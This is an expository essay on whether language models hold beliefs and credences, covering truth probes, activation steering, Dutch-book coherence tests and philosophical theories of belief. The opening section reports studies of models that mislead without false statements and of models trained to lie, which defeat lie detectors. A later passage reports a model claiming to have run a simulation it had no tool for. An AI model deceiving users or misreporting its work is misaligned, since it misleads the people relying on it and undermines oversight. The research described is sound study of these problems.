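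Honesty also differs from truth. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. A perfect truth probe would mark each of these misleading statements as true. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to say the opposite of the beliefs shown in their written reasoning. Lie detection methods based on activations or token probabilities had worked better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie, but their accuracy dropped sharply on these 13.

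### Whether the model uses the signal

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but later layers might not use it. Researchers usually test this by changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes.

Ravfogel and colleagues subtracted Llama-3-8B's average vector for false statements from its average for true ones, then added three times the difference at layer 11. This tended to make the correct word more probable, even after misleading false sentences. Ying and colleagues compared directions in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using 1,024 factual questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Moving the activations along directions specific to one domain multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 1.05 on average. Moving them along the general direction, which detects falsehoods most widely, lowered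 the odds slightly, multiplying them by about 0.93. The changes were largest when the model already strongly favoured the right answer, and tiny when it favoured the wrong one. The general direction may therefore be a blend of narrower signals, only some of which affect the answers.

Probe scores also correlate weakly with behaviour. When Sturgeon and colleagues challenged their role-playing models with "Are you sure?", the models defended about 27% of statements with a fairly high probe score and 7% of those with a fairly low one, a correlation of 0.21. Models that had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice showed a stronger change. Their denials of historical atrocities moved 28% of the way towards the true end of the scale, and the 70-billion-parameter model defended its false claims 56% of the time.

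Information that a model contains but doesn't express is easiest to study in wrong answers. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 factual questions each. When a model favoured the wrong first token, they tested whether they could pick out the right one in the middle layers from a set that also included up to eight answers to similar questions, such as other people's birthplaces. A trained probe picked out the right token in 27% to 31% of the failures. A control probe trained on random labels did so in 10% to 15%, close to the one in nine expected from guessing. Two other decoding methods gave 23% to 43%, but all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of the failures, so estimates of how often a model contains the answer depend on the method used.

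The failures happen at the last step, where the model scores each token by how far the final vector points in that token's direction. When Ruscio and Thompson raised this quantity for the right token to its typical level in successful answers, the token ranked first in 83% to 92% of the failures, compared with less than 1% after a random change of the same size. But the researchers have to know the answer to make this change, and it worked no better when the answer had been decodable beforehand, so the result doesn't show that the model was close to giving the right answer. Even with the change, only 31% to 38% of the complete answers were right.

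Comparing prompts is more informative. When a model answered a question correctly in one format but incorrectly in another, Ruscio and Thompson copied the activations entering the last quarter of the layers from the correct run into the incorrect one. The model then produced the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the copied activations came from a different question. The difference is large, although there were only 18 to 45 such pairs per model. The activations carry information about the particular fact, and the later layers use that information when there is enough of it.

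They also removed the component from which they had decoded the right answer. This cut the odds of the right token against its strongest competitor by a factor of 4 to 33, while removing a random component of the same size hardly changed them. They treat this result as provisional because repeated questions may have mixed up some of the records. If it holds, the information affected the models' outputs even when they answered wrongly, though too weakly to outweigh the support for another answer. But decoding the right answer doesn't show that a model marks its wrong answer as false. For example, "Canberra" could be decodable in a model that answers "Sydney" even if nothing in the model marks "Sydney" as false.

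## Whether these states amount to beliefs

Researchers using probes have found information about truth inside language models, and some signs that models use it. Herrmann and Levinstein ask what else must be true before it makes sense to call an internal state of this kind a belief. They look inside the network partly because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes don't work well on language models. An economist can offer a person a choice between a dollar if one claim is true and a dollar if another is, and infer that the person thinks the chosen claim is more likely. A model can't collect the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

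### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A pattern of activity can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help to explain why a model performs well. The test covers only settled questions on which the model had good evidence in training. A pattern meets the condition if a probe can use it to sort most settled statements correctly. Similarly, a traveller trying to interpret an unknown language assumes that the speakers are mostly right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, though perhaps not about harder ones. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, because a model may have learned from bad text, but reasonableness is much harder to test. Researchers can look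 for false beliefs, such as that Sydney is Australia's capital, only once they have a probe that works on true ones.

Coherence requires a probe's readings to fit together. If the probe gives 0.95 to "Paris is in France", it should give about 0.05 to "Paris is not in France". It should give the same reading for "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". It should also work on combined statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

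Uniformity requires one method of reading the model's activity to work across subjects. If the direction that marks true statements about cities marks false ones about numbers, the pattern does not meet this condition. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the condition exists for researchers' benefit. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not use a probe trained on cities to find out what the model believes about a job applicant.

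The last condition, use, is that the model relies on the pattern when it produces text. In one example, a user is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shifted the activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that it had been using the pattern as a belief. Real cases are harder to interpret because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. Even a model trying to deceive someone does better if it has the facts right.

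Current probes meet the accuracy condition best. They often fail on negated or harder statements, transfer between some kinds of truth but not others, and find directions that mostly have small effects on a model's answers. If no pattern met the conditions well, Herrmann and Levinstein would not find it very useful to speak of the model's beliefs.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

Coherence is the easiest of these conditions to test on a large scale, because the tester doesn't need to know which statements are true. The standard test uses bets. Suppose Anna has a credence of 0.70 that the pharmacy is open and 0.45 that it is not. A bet on a claim pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so Anna should regard 0.70 and 0.45 as fair prices for the two bets. If she buys both, this happens:

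| | Pharmacy open | Pharmacy not open |
|---|---|---|
| Price of both bets | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Payment from the bet that it is open | 1 | 0 |
| Payment from the bet that it is not | 0 | 1 |
| Anna's result | −0.15 | −0.15 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If Anna's credences were 0.50 and 0.30 instead, a bookmaker could buy both bets from her for 0.80 and collect 1. Her sure loss is always the difference between 1 and the sum of the two credences. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book against a finite set of credences exists if and only if the credences break the rules of probability.

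The size of the loss can measure a language model's incoherence even though the model loses no money. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculate the most a bookmaker could be sure of winning with bets whose payouts add up to 1. Against Anna, the bookmaker would make two bets with a payout of 0.5 each and win 0.075. This number is also how far her credences are from being coherent. She could make them coherent by changing each by 0.075, to 0.625 and 0.375, and changing both by less than that would not be enough.

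### Separate chats and single chats

Andrews and Sarkar gave fifteen models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall within a certain range. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked fourteen questions, one for each range or combination of ranges, each in a new session. In one especially incoherent case, the answers were 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise and 0.8167 for either, although the first two add up to 0.7833.

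Across 100 combinations of stock and date, the average sure win ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. To make the Mistral model's answers coherent, at least one probability in a set would typically have to change by about 0.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

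Random sampling explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were the same in all five repetitions. Its answers also depended on irrelevant remarks in the prompt. They became less coherent when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning, and much less coherent when the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. The incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all fourteen questions in one prompt.

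Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about politics, business and other events. They tested three models on ten scenarios for each of three rules. Here are some of the answers that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in separate chats:

| Rule | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 100% | Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 1, 2026? Will it not? | 35% and 88% |
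| A stronger claim is no more probable than a weaker one | Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026? At least 75%? | 60% and 80% |
| Two wordings of a claim get the same probability | Will there be at least 1,000 deaths from direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027? Will the death toll reach four figures? | 3% and 10% |

In separate chats, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions came one after another in the same chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. The rates for separate chats may exaggerate the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted every violation, however small, and sampled the answers at random, so a model might have given different numbers if asked the same question twice. A few of the rewordings are also inexact,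 since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation that their separate chats share. If a model had a stored credence that China would blockade Taiwan, we would expect it to give roughly the same number in every chat. Within a single chat, a model that has already written 35% needs only arithmetic to give 65% for the negation. People also try to be consistent with what they have just said, but if Anna told one neighbour 35% and told another 88% for the negation, we would doubt that she had a settled opinion.

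How well the models revised probabilities also depended on how much they could write before answering. In one task from Filbry and colleagues, four invented proteins were equally likely at first, and a laboratory measurement had a probability density of 0.354 for the first, 0.012 for the second and almost zero for the other two. Bayes' rule then gives the first protein a probability of 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967. Gemma-4-31B gave it 0.643 when it had to answer at once, and 0.967 when it could reason first. In a harder task that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro had no programming tool but described running the simulation anyway, and gave one protein a probability of 0.847 when the correct figure was 0.261. With the tool, it wrote a correct program and got 0.266. Single answers without reasoning are therefore a poor measure of what a current model can work out.

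### The same model measured in two ways

The result also depends on how researchers get a probability out of a model. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 160 texts, each of which had exactly one of three labels. For example, a second sentence might follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked whether it was true that the label applied and whether it was true that it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions. They compared Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, with Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers such questions with a probability instead of text. For Qwen, they recorded both the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, rescaled to add up to 1, and the probabilities the model wrote when asked for them:

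| | Jev | Qwen, next token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of a pair's sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with "yes" above 0.5 for both questions | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "yes" below 0.5 for both questions | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Qwen often rejected both a statement and its negation when judged by its next-token probabilities. For the label meaning that the second sentence followed from the first, it gave an average probability of 0.11 that the label applied and 0.42 that it did not. When Qwen wrote out its probabilities instead, it leaned towards accepting both. Li and colleagues infer that some of the incoherence comes from the method of measurement rather than the model's underlying judgement.

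Jev was more coherent on average, but its errors were about five times what random variation between repeated answers could explain. When Li and colleagues asked about the three labels separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. Psychologists also find this kind of excess in people.

Base models do badly on a test that uses only next-token probabilities. Richardson and colleagues found that the twelve models had trouble with incompatible places, as well as with "not" and broader categories. Exactly one of "France" and "Germany" should be an acceptable continuation of "Paris is in", but the rescaled probabilities fitted this rule better than coin flips in only 9% to 32% of these examples, depending on the model. A model also fails the test if it gives both countries a low probability, perhaps because other words are more likely there. The failures therefore don't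 show that a model treats Paris as being in two countries.

### Calibrated but incoherent, coherent but wrong

Neither coherence nor calibration guarantees the other. Forecaster B, described earlier, gives 0.9 to fifty statements, of which 45 are true, and 0.1 to fifty others, of which five are true. If B also gives 0.5 to the negation of every statement, it is perfectly calibrated on the statements, on the negations and on all 200 together, because half of the 100 negations are true. But B is incoherent, because its credences in each statement and its negation add up to 1.4 or 0.6 instead of 1. A bookmaker could win 0.4 on each pair. A language model might behave like B if it had good information about plain statements but lost it whenever a question contained "not".

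Calibration does rule out errors that all go in one direction. If 30% of some statements are true, 70% of their negations are, so someone who is calibrated on both sets must have average credences of 0.3 and 0.7, which add up to 1. B's excesses and shortfalls cancel in this way, but Jev's don't. Exactly one label in three applied to each text, but Jev gave the labels an average probability of 0.38, so it was miscalibrated as well as incoherent. Li and colleagues could establish this without checking which labels were correct.

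Incoherence also makes B less accurate than it could be. If B gives a statement a credence of 0.9 and its negation 0.5, changing these to 0.7 and 0.3 lowers the total squared error by 0.08, whether the statement is true or false. Keeping 0.9 and changing the negation to 0.1 would be better still on average, but that requires a way to tell which number is more reliable, and coherence alone doesn't provide one.

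Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. Kadane's forecaster, who was certain of rain on every odd-numbered day, was coherent but soon wrong. A model that assigns probability 1 to Sydney being the capital of Australia and 0 to every other city is also coherent, and a bookmaker who doesn't know the answer can't be sure of winning against it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore require accuracy as well as coherence.

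### Is there a credence to measure?

Keeling and Street argue that most researchers who write that a model is 80% confident mean it literally, though they could mean only that some token has a probability of 0.8, or that the number is useful as a warning to users. These researchers apply such descriptions to claims about the world, not just to claims about which token comes next. They also distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person, which would be pointless if the model had no confidence of its own.

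The best argument Keeling and Street find for the truth of these descriptions is that credences would explain what models can do. For example, a model that has moved through a simulated building by typing "left" and "right" can describe the layout afterwards. Degrees of confidence about where things are would explain this, but so might patterns learned from text. A successful probe doesn't show that a model has beliefs either, because the probe may be detecting something else. If a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true propositions, a probe could use those to predict truth. Keeling and Street conclude that credences in models are plausible but that the evidence is inconclusive, and that current methods may fail to measure credences even if models have them.

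Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, are more optimistic and propose a definition. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the replies that agree, and do the same for all those that disagree. Then

credence in p = agreement / (agreement + disagreement)

If "yes", "sure" and similar replies have a total probability of 0.60 and "no" and its equivalents have 0.15, the credence is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. The remaining 0.25 belongs to replies that don't answer the question.

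Keeling and Street reject the same formula because it leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim, and because it can give a different result when the question is worded differently. Hofweber and colleagues answer the first objection by treating such hedges as comments on the speaker's own confidence. On their view, a hedge ought to match the credence, so it should not be part of what defines the credence. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't solve the problem with wording.

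The tests of coherence make the measurement problem more pressing, because different methods give the same model different credences. Li and colleagues' next-token method is close to this formula, but counts only "yes" and "no". If it measured Qwen's credences, those for a claim and its negation would add up to a total that differs from 1 by 0.29 on average. The probabilities Qwen writes out would give it different credences, with errors mostly in the opposite direction. If Qwen has credences, at least one method must measure them wrongly. Poor results may therefore reflect faulty measurement, and good ones may reflect arithmetic in the model's written answer. None of the four studies measured the internal patterns to which Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition applies.

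### Whether a model's states aim at truth

Hofweber and colleagues doubt that a purely pretrained model's states are beliefs, even if they represent the world. A false belief is defective just because it is false. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is making a mistake, but someone who only imagines it is not. A pretrained model's states serve to predict text, and a simple but false picture of the world would serve that purpose perfectly if it predicted text best. On this argument, truth is not the standard for these states, so they are not beliefs even when they are accurate.

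The same reasoning applies to coherence. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is neither rational nor irrational, because the norms of rationality don't apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues think people should be coherent because they are trying to represent a world that contains no contradictions. A pretrained model learns from text full of contradictions, so on this view the norm of coherence doesn't apply to it, and the base models in Richardson and colleagues' tests were not being irrational.

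As noted earlier, natural selection favours reproduction rather than truth. If the purpose of training sets the standard for a network's states, natural selection should presumably set it for ours, and a false belief that helped someone have more children would not be defective. One could reply that parts of the brain have the specific job of getting things right, because that is how they contribute to reproduction. But parts of a pretrained network could have the same job, if getting things right is how they contribute to prediction. It is therefore hard to argue from the training objective alone that base models lack beliefs without also raising doubts about whether people have them.

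Hofweber and colleagues think that assistants may well have beliefs, because rewarding truthful answers can make truth a standard for their internal states, and the norms of coherence then apply. Training on text chosen for its truth, or connecting a model to a camera, might have the same effect. They acknowledge that human raters reward answers they believe to be true, which are not always true. This problem is smaller when a program checks the answer to a mathematical problem, as often happens in reinforcement learning, but most claims about the world have no such check.

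In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that a program designed to produce convincing text is indifferent to truth, even when its sentences are true. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech meant to make an impression without regard for the truth. Frankfurt distinguished this from lying, because a liar cares about the truth enough to hide it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater also argue that "hallucination" is a misleading word for the program's errors, because it produces true sentences in the same way.

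Hicks and colleagues' argument is strongest for a base model, which continues a hoax as readily as an encyclopedia entry. Rewarding correct answers and penalizing guesses weakens the argument for assistants, but developers reward other things too, as suggested by the probes that ranked false answers that followed instructions above true answers that didn't. Indifference to the truth of what one writes also doesn't imply a lack of beliefs. A salesman who doesn't care whether his pitch is true can still believe that it is raining and take an umbrella. Hicks and colleagues' conclusion is about a model's assertions, and it would take a further argument to show that nothing inside the model works as a belief.

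### Contact with the world and dispositions to act

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raise a more basic doubt with their thought experiment about an octopus that learns to predict the messages sent through a cable. A system trained only on strings of symbols may have no states that are about coconuts or capitals, in which case it has nothing to believe. Herrmann and Levinstein mention the reply that words refer through the history of their use, and also the view of some philosophers and scientists that a concept's meaning depends on its role among other concepts. On this view, a model can represent Canberra because its states for Canberra, Australia and parliament are related in the right ways. People who think meaning requires contact with the things themselves will not accept this, but their objection is weaker against models trained on images as well as text.

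Shanahan holds that belief requires the ability to check claims, and web search and programming tools give a model some of that ability, as when Gemini replaced an invented simulation with a real one. But what a model learns this way normally lasts only as long as the conversation, because without a memory feature it starts each new chat in the same state. Anna, by contrast, still knows the next day that the pharmacy was shut. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether belief requires stability over time, noting that philosophers disagree more about such requirements than about coherence at a single moment.

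Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), ask whether a model has internal representations and whether it has stable dispositions to act. They argue that it has representations on each of the main philosophical theories of representation, but they found the evidence for stable dispositions inconclusive. Such dispositions matter because beliefs work together with desires to produce actions. Anna's belief leads her to the corner because she also wants something from the pharmacy. If a model has no lasting aims, it is unclear what its representations would combine with to produce actions.

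Language models' behaviour offers more evidence about belief now than it did in 2024, when Herrmann and Levinstein wrote that the models do no long-term planning. Models now plan and carry out long tasks as agents, so an observer can see whether a model that reports a file as missing also stops trying to open it. Anyone who attributes beliefs to a system whenever doing so predicts its actions well now has a stronger case for attributing them to models. The evidence helps less with Herrmann and Levinstein's approach, which also requires researchers to find the state that guides the action.

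### The model and the character

An assistant can write as Darwin in one chat and as a flat-earther in the next. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that even its ordinary helpful voice is a character. They use a guessing game to show how a language model differs from a person. A person thinks of an object and answers questions about it until someone guesses it, but a model may not have settled on any object. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues warn against supposing that an actor with its own opinions stands behind the characters.

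If this is right, a belief that an assistant professes belongs to the character, much as Sherlock Holmes's beliefs belong to him in a story. The experiments by Filbry and colleagues fit this picture fairly well. Within one chat, the earlier answers establish what the character thinks, and later answers agree with them. Contradictions are common between separate chats, which share no such record.

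When Llama 3.3 70B played characters with false beliefs, probes of its internal activity still distinguished the true answers from the false ones that the characters gave. The network therefore represents facts that the character gets wrong, which a description of the character alone would omit. This representation is the best candidate for a belief of the model itself. The case would be stronger if experiments showed that the model relies on it while playing the part, as a liar relies on knowing the truth. For example, shifting the activity that marks the earth as round might change how the model, speaking as a flat-earther, explains away photographs from space.

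## Whether human belief is a matter of degree

The objection that a language model has only probabilities counts against the model if people have something more than probabilities, but not otherwise. Philosophers disagree about whether an outright belief, such as Anna's belief that the pharmacy is open, is anything more than a high credence.

### Belief as a basis of action

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey gave the classic account of degrees of belief in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. He denied that they are strengths of feeling, because people often have almost no feeling about the things they are surest of, such as that the floor will hold. Ramsey wanted to measure belief "qua basis of action", a phrase that Richard Jeffrey quotes with approval in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983).

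In one of Ramsey's examples, a walker at a crossroads thinks one of the roads is probably right and sets off along it. Someone who would know the way is standing some distance off in a field. Suppose taking the wrong road would add 40 minutes to the journey. If the walker's credence that the chosen road is right is p, not asking adds 40 × (1 − p) minutes on average. A walker who would detour at most 10 minutes to ask therefore has a credence of 1 − 10/40 = 0.75.

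This calculation takes for granted that every minute matters equally to the walker. Bets have the same problem, since a second thousand pounds may be worth less to someone than the first. Ramsey's solution was to work out values and credences together from a person's preferences:

1. Find a proposition that Anna doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. If she doesn't mind whether the better of two prizes goes with heads or with tails, her credence in heads is 1/2.
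2. Use the coin to measure value. A sure prize that she likes exactly as much as a toss between the best prize and the worst is worth half as much as the best, if the worst counts as 0 and the best as 1. Further tosses between these prizes fill in the rest of the scale.
3. Offer her a gamble that pays the best prize if the pharmacy is open and the worst if it is shut. If she likes this exactly as much as a sure prize worth 0.95, her credence that the pharmacy is open is 0.95.

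Credences also explain actions that outright beliefs don't. Anna believes that nobody will steal her £600 bicycle this year, yet she pays £10 to insure it against theft. If we consider only her belief, she seems to be wasting money. But if her credence in a theft is 0.02, her expected loss without insurance is £12, so the policy is worth buying.

### Doing without outright belief

In *Probable Knowledge* (1968), Jeffrey argued that philosophers should give the notion of knowledge less importance and let belief take over its role. By belief he meant graded belief, or credence, and he doubted that people have any other kind.

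The usual rule for learning from evidence is hard to reconcile with the view that all belief is a matter of degree. When someone learns E, their new credence in a hypothesis H should be their old credence in H and E together, divided by their old credence in E. Henry Kyburg points out in *Full Belief* that this gives E itself a probability of 1. But on that view no statement about the world should ever reach 1, so it seems nobody could learn anything by this rule.

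Jeffrey answered with an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. You are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare, and you know the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. Your credence in each is 0.5. When the voice begins, your credence in Gielgud rises to 0.9. Something in the sound justifies the change, but you can't describe it in a sentence, so there is no statement E that you have become certain of.

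Your other credences can still change in an orderly way. Let H be the proposition that the reader loved the actress Vivien Leigh, whom Olivier married. If p stands for your old credences and q for your new ones, then

q(H) = q(Olivier) × p(H | Olivier) + q(Gielgud) × p(H | Gielgud)

Suppose your credence in H was 0.95 given that the reader was Olivier and 0.05 given that it was Gielgud. Before the recording, your credence in H was 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. Afterwards it is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14. The formula is right as long as the voice is evidence only about who is reading, not about whom either man loved. Jeffrey thinks most everyday learning is like this, as when we recognise a friend's handwriting or the smell of a familiar food.

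People don't have a credence of exactly 0.14 in anything, and Jeffrey doesn't assume that they do. He represents a state of belief by a set of probability assignments. For example, someone with credences of 0.3 in A and 0.8 in B is committed only to a credence between 0.1 and 0.3 that both are true, and may have no exact number in mind. Konstantin Genin describes an older and more radical doubt from John Maynard Keynes, who proposed in 1921 that degrees of belief may have an order but no numerical size, and that some pairs can't be compared at all.

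Jeffrey's view implies that much ordinary talk is false. People constantly explain each other's behaviour by saying what they believe, and Elizabeth Jackson objects in *The relationship between belief and credence* (2020) that getting rid of belief would mean they are all mistaken. At the opposite extreme, the philosopher Richard Holton holds that people cannot form credences and that all-out belief is their natural state.

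### The Lockean thesis and two paradoxes

A simpler way to keep both attitudes is the Lockean thesis, named after John Locke, which holds that to believe something is to have a credence in it above some threshold. Andrew Moon and Elizabeth Jackson, in *Credence* (2020), repeat a comparison by the philosopher Mark Kaplan. A millionaire is just someone with enough money, not someone who also has a special possession called millionairehood, and a believer is likewise just someone with enough confidence. Jackson uses the name "Lockean thesis" only for the related claim that it is *rational* to believe something if and only if a high credence in it is rational. The two paradoxes below are mainly about rational belief.

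It is hard to say where the threshold for belief should be. Most proposals put it between 0.5 and 1. One suggestion is about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio, and a few philosophers argue that it can sometimes be below 0.5. Here the threshold will be 0.95, and a credence of exactly 0.95 will count as belief.

Kyburg found the lottery paradox in 1961. A fair lottery has 100 tickets, one of which will win. Your credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.99, so according to the thesis you should believe that it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. If someone who should believe two things should also believe both together, you should believe that all 100 tickets will lose, even though you know that one of them will win.

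The preface paradox, which the logician David Makinson published in 1965, raises the same problem without a lottery. Suppose an author has carefully checked the 300 claims in a book and is 99% sure of each. The author believes each claim, so by the combining rule should believe that the book contains no errors. But if the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The author should expect about three mistakes, and could reasonably admit in the preface that there are probably some.

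The credence falls at almost the same rate in both cases to begin with:

| Number of statements joined together | All these tickets will lose | All these claims are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 300 | – | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.95, you may believe that the first five tickets will all lose, but not that the first six will.

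The two cases challenge the thesis in opposite directions. Many people are reluctant to say outright that their ticket will lose, which suggests that high credence isn't sufficient for belief. An author, however, seems entitled to believe each claim in the book. If the combining rule holds, the author should then believe the whole book despite having a credence of only 0.05 in it, so high credence isn't necessary either. Jackson points out that weakening the thesis in one direction deals with only one of the paradoxes. The preface is still a problem if high credence is necessary but not sufficient for rational belief, and the lottery is still a problem if high credence is sufficient but not necessary.

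### Replies to the paradoxes

Kyburg himself responded by dropping the combining rule, and many defenders of the Lockean thesis have followed him. You believe that each ticket will lose, and you also believe that one will win. These beliefs can't all be true, but you never have to believe the contradiction itself, because your credence in it is 0. But dropping the rule makes it harder to reason from several beliefs at once, as people do. If Anna believes that the pharmacy is open, that it stocks her tablets and that she has her purse with her, she would like to conclude that she can buy the tablets. Without the rule, she has to check that the three together are still probable enough. Hardly anyone reasons this carefully, though by the measure used in the table above, six statements are already too risky to believe together.

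Another reply is to let the threshold rise with the stakes. If Anna wants something for a mild headache, 0.95 may be enough for her to believe that the pharmacy is open. If she urgently needs medicine for a child, the threshold may be 0.99, and she no longer believes it, although her evidence hasn't changed. But a higher threshold doesn't remove the lottery paradox by itself. With a threshold of 0.999, the paradox returns in a lottery with 1,000 tickets. Defenders of this approach therefore also let the threshold depend on the question someone is considering. When you think about all the tickets together, it rises so high that you have no belief about whether any particular ticket will lose. This saves the combining rule, but people then gain and lose beliefs just by changing the question they are considering. The author would also need a credence of about 0.9998 in each claim to reach 0.95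 for the whole book.

Hannes Leitgeb, a philosopher and logician, requires the credence to be stable as well as high. On a simple version of this view, you may believe something only if your credence in it would stay above one half whatever you learned, as long as what you learned was consistent with your beliefs. Suppose you believed that ticket 1 will lose, and then learned that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. Your credence that ticket 1 will lose would drop from 0.99 to 0.5, so it isn't stable and you shouldn't have held the belief. Leitgeb proves that beliefs that pass this test are consistent and can always be combined.

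However, stability depends on which possibilities you distinguish. If you ask only whether your own ticket will win, there are two possibilities, and you leave out anything you could learn about the other tickets. Your belief that you will lose then passes the test, so Leitgeb's theory also makes belief depend on the question being asked. Leitgeb suggests that an author who publishes a book is committed only to the vast majority of its claims. That commitment is safe, since the probability that at least 290 of the 300 claims are true is above 0.999, but accepting this view means giving up the natural idea that the author believes each claim.

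Each of these replies has drawbacks. Dropping the combining rule seems the least objectionable, because it follows directly from the way small risks add up, whereas the other two make a person's beliefs change when their evidence doesn't. But it is attractive only to someone who already thinks belief is a kind of confidence.

### Which attitude is basic?

Jackson sorts the views on this into credence-first, belief-first and dualist ones.

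The Lockean thesis, read as an account of what belief is, is a credence-first view. The great advantage of such views is that a single attitude accounts for the differences in strength between people's beliefs, for the insured bicycle and for what people say they believe. But confidence and belief seem to work differently in thought. Jackson, in *Belief and Credence* (2019), observes that a credence of 0.99 that it is raining leaves open the possibility that it isn't, in a way that believing it is raining does not. Some credence-first philosophers respond by identifying belief with a credence of 1. This removes the difference, but it implies that Anna ought to bet her house against a penny that the pharmacy is open, and that she can't be surer of one belief than of another. Defenders reply that a credence of 1 isn't the same as certainty and that its link to betting is looser than people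 think, but this reply gives up part of what made Ramsey's measure attractive.

On the belief-first view, a credence is a belief about probability. Moon and Jackson hold that having a credence of 0.6 that it will rain is just believing that it is 0.6 likely to rain. The degree is part of what the person believes, rather than how strongly they believe it. This view also needs only one kind of mental state, and it fits how people usually express confidence, by saying things like "she's probably at the mall". Only one of the two authors accepts the view they defend. The other is a dualist who thinks that philosophers have dismissed it too quickly.

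The main objection is that it is unclear what "probability" means in such beliefs. David Christensen considers someone with a credence of 0.4 that a student cheated on a test. If probability is the person's own degree of confidence, the credence becomes a belief about itself. If it is a frequency, the person must be thinking about some class of students of whom 40% cheat, which seems far-fetched. Moon and Jackson answer that "probability" has a third, everyday sense, which has to do with how well a person's evidence or knowledge supports a claim. Before working it out, someone might say that 567 × 123 = 69,741 is unlikely but possible, and afterwards that it is very likely. They can't be talking about a frequency, because the equation is true in every case.

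Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Are credences beliefs about probability?* (2026), thinks that having a high credence in a claim can't simply mean believing that the evidence makes it probable. We can imagine someone who is confident of a claim, says so and bets on it, but who also judges that the evidence gives it a low probability. Perhaps such a person is irrational, but the description makes sense, and on this view it would be nonsense. Schwarz also objects that the numbers are only a convention. We could measure confidence from 0 to 100, or by logarithms, without changing anyone's state of mind, so it is odd to build a particular number into what the person believes. Young children and animals are a further difficulty, since they seem to be more or less confident of things without having a concept of probability.

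Dualists hold that people have both beliefs and credences, and that neither reduces to the other. The best argument for this comes from cases of purely statistical evidence, such as one by Lara Buchak that Jackson quotes. You leave your phone in a seminar room with two people, Jake and Barbara, and when you return one of them has stolen it. All you have to go on is that men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake did it should be 10/11, or about 0.91. Yet it seems wrong to believe that he did it, and still more wrong to blame him. Making the statistic 100 to 1 would raise the credence to 0.99 without making it any fairer to blame him. But if a fairly reliable witness had seen Jake take the phone, it would seem reasonable to believe he stole it, even with a credence of only 0.91. So belief appears to require a certain kind of evidence, however high the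 credence.

Defenders of the Lockean thesis can reply that it is rational to believe that Jake did it, but wrong to punish or blame someone on statistical grounds. This reply is plausible because we often form beliefs from statistics when nobody's reputation is at stake, for example that a stranger's new car will start tomorrow. Our reluctance to believe that Jake did it may therefore come more from morality than from a rule about belief.

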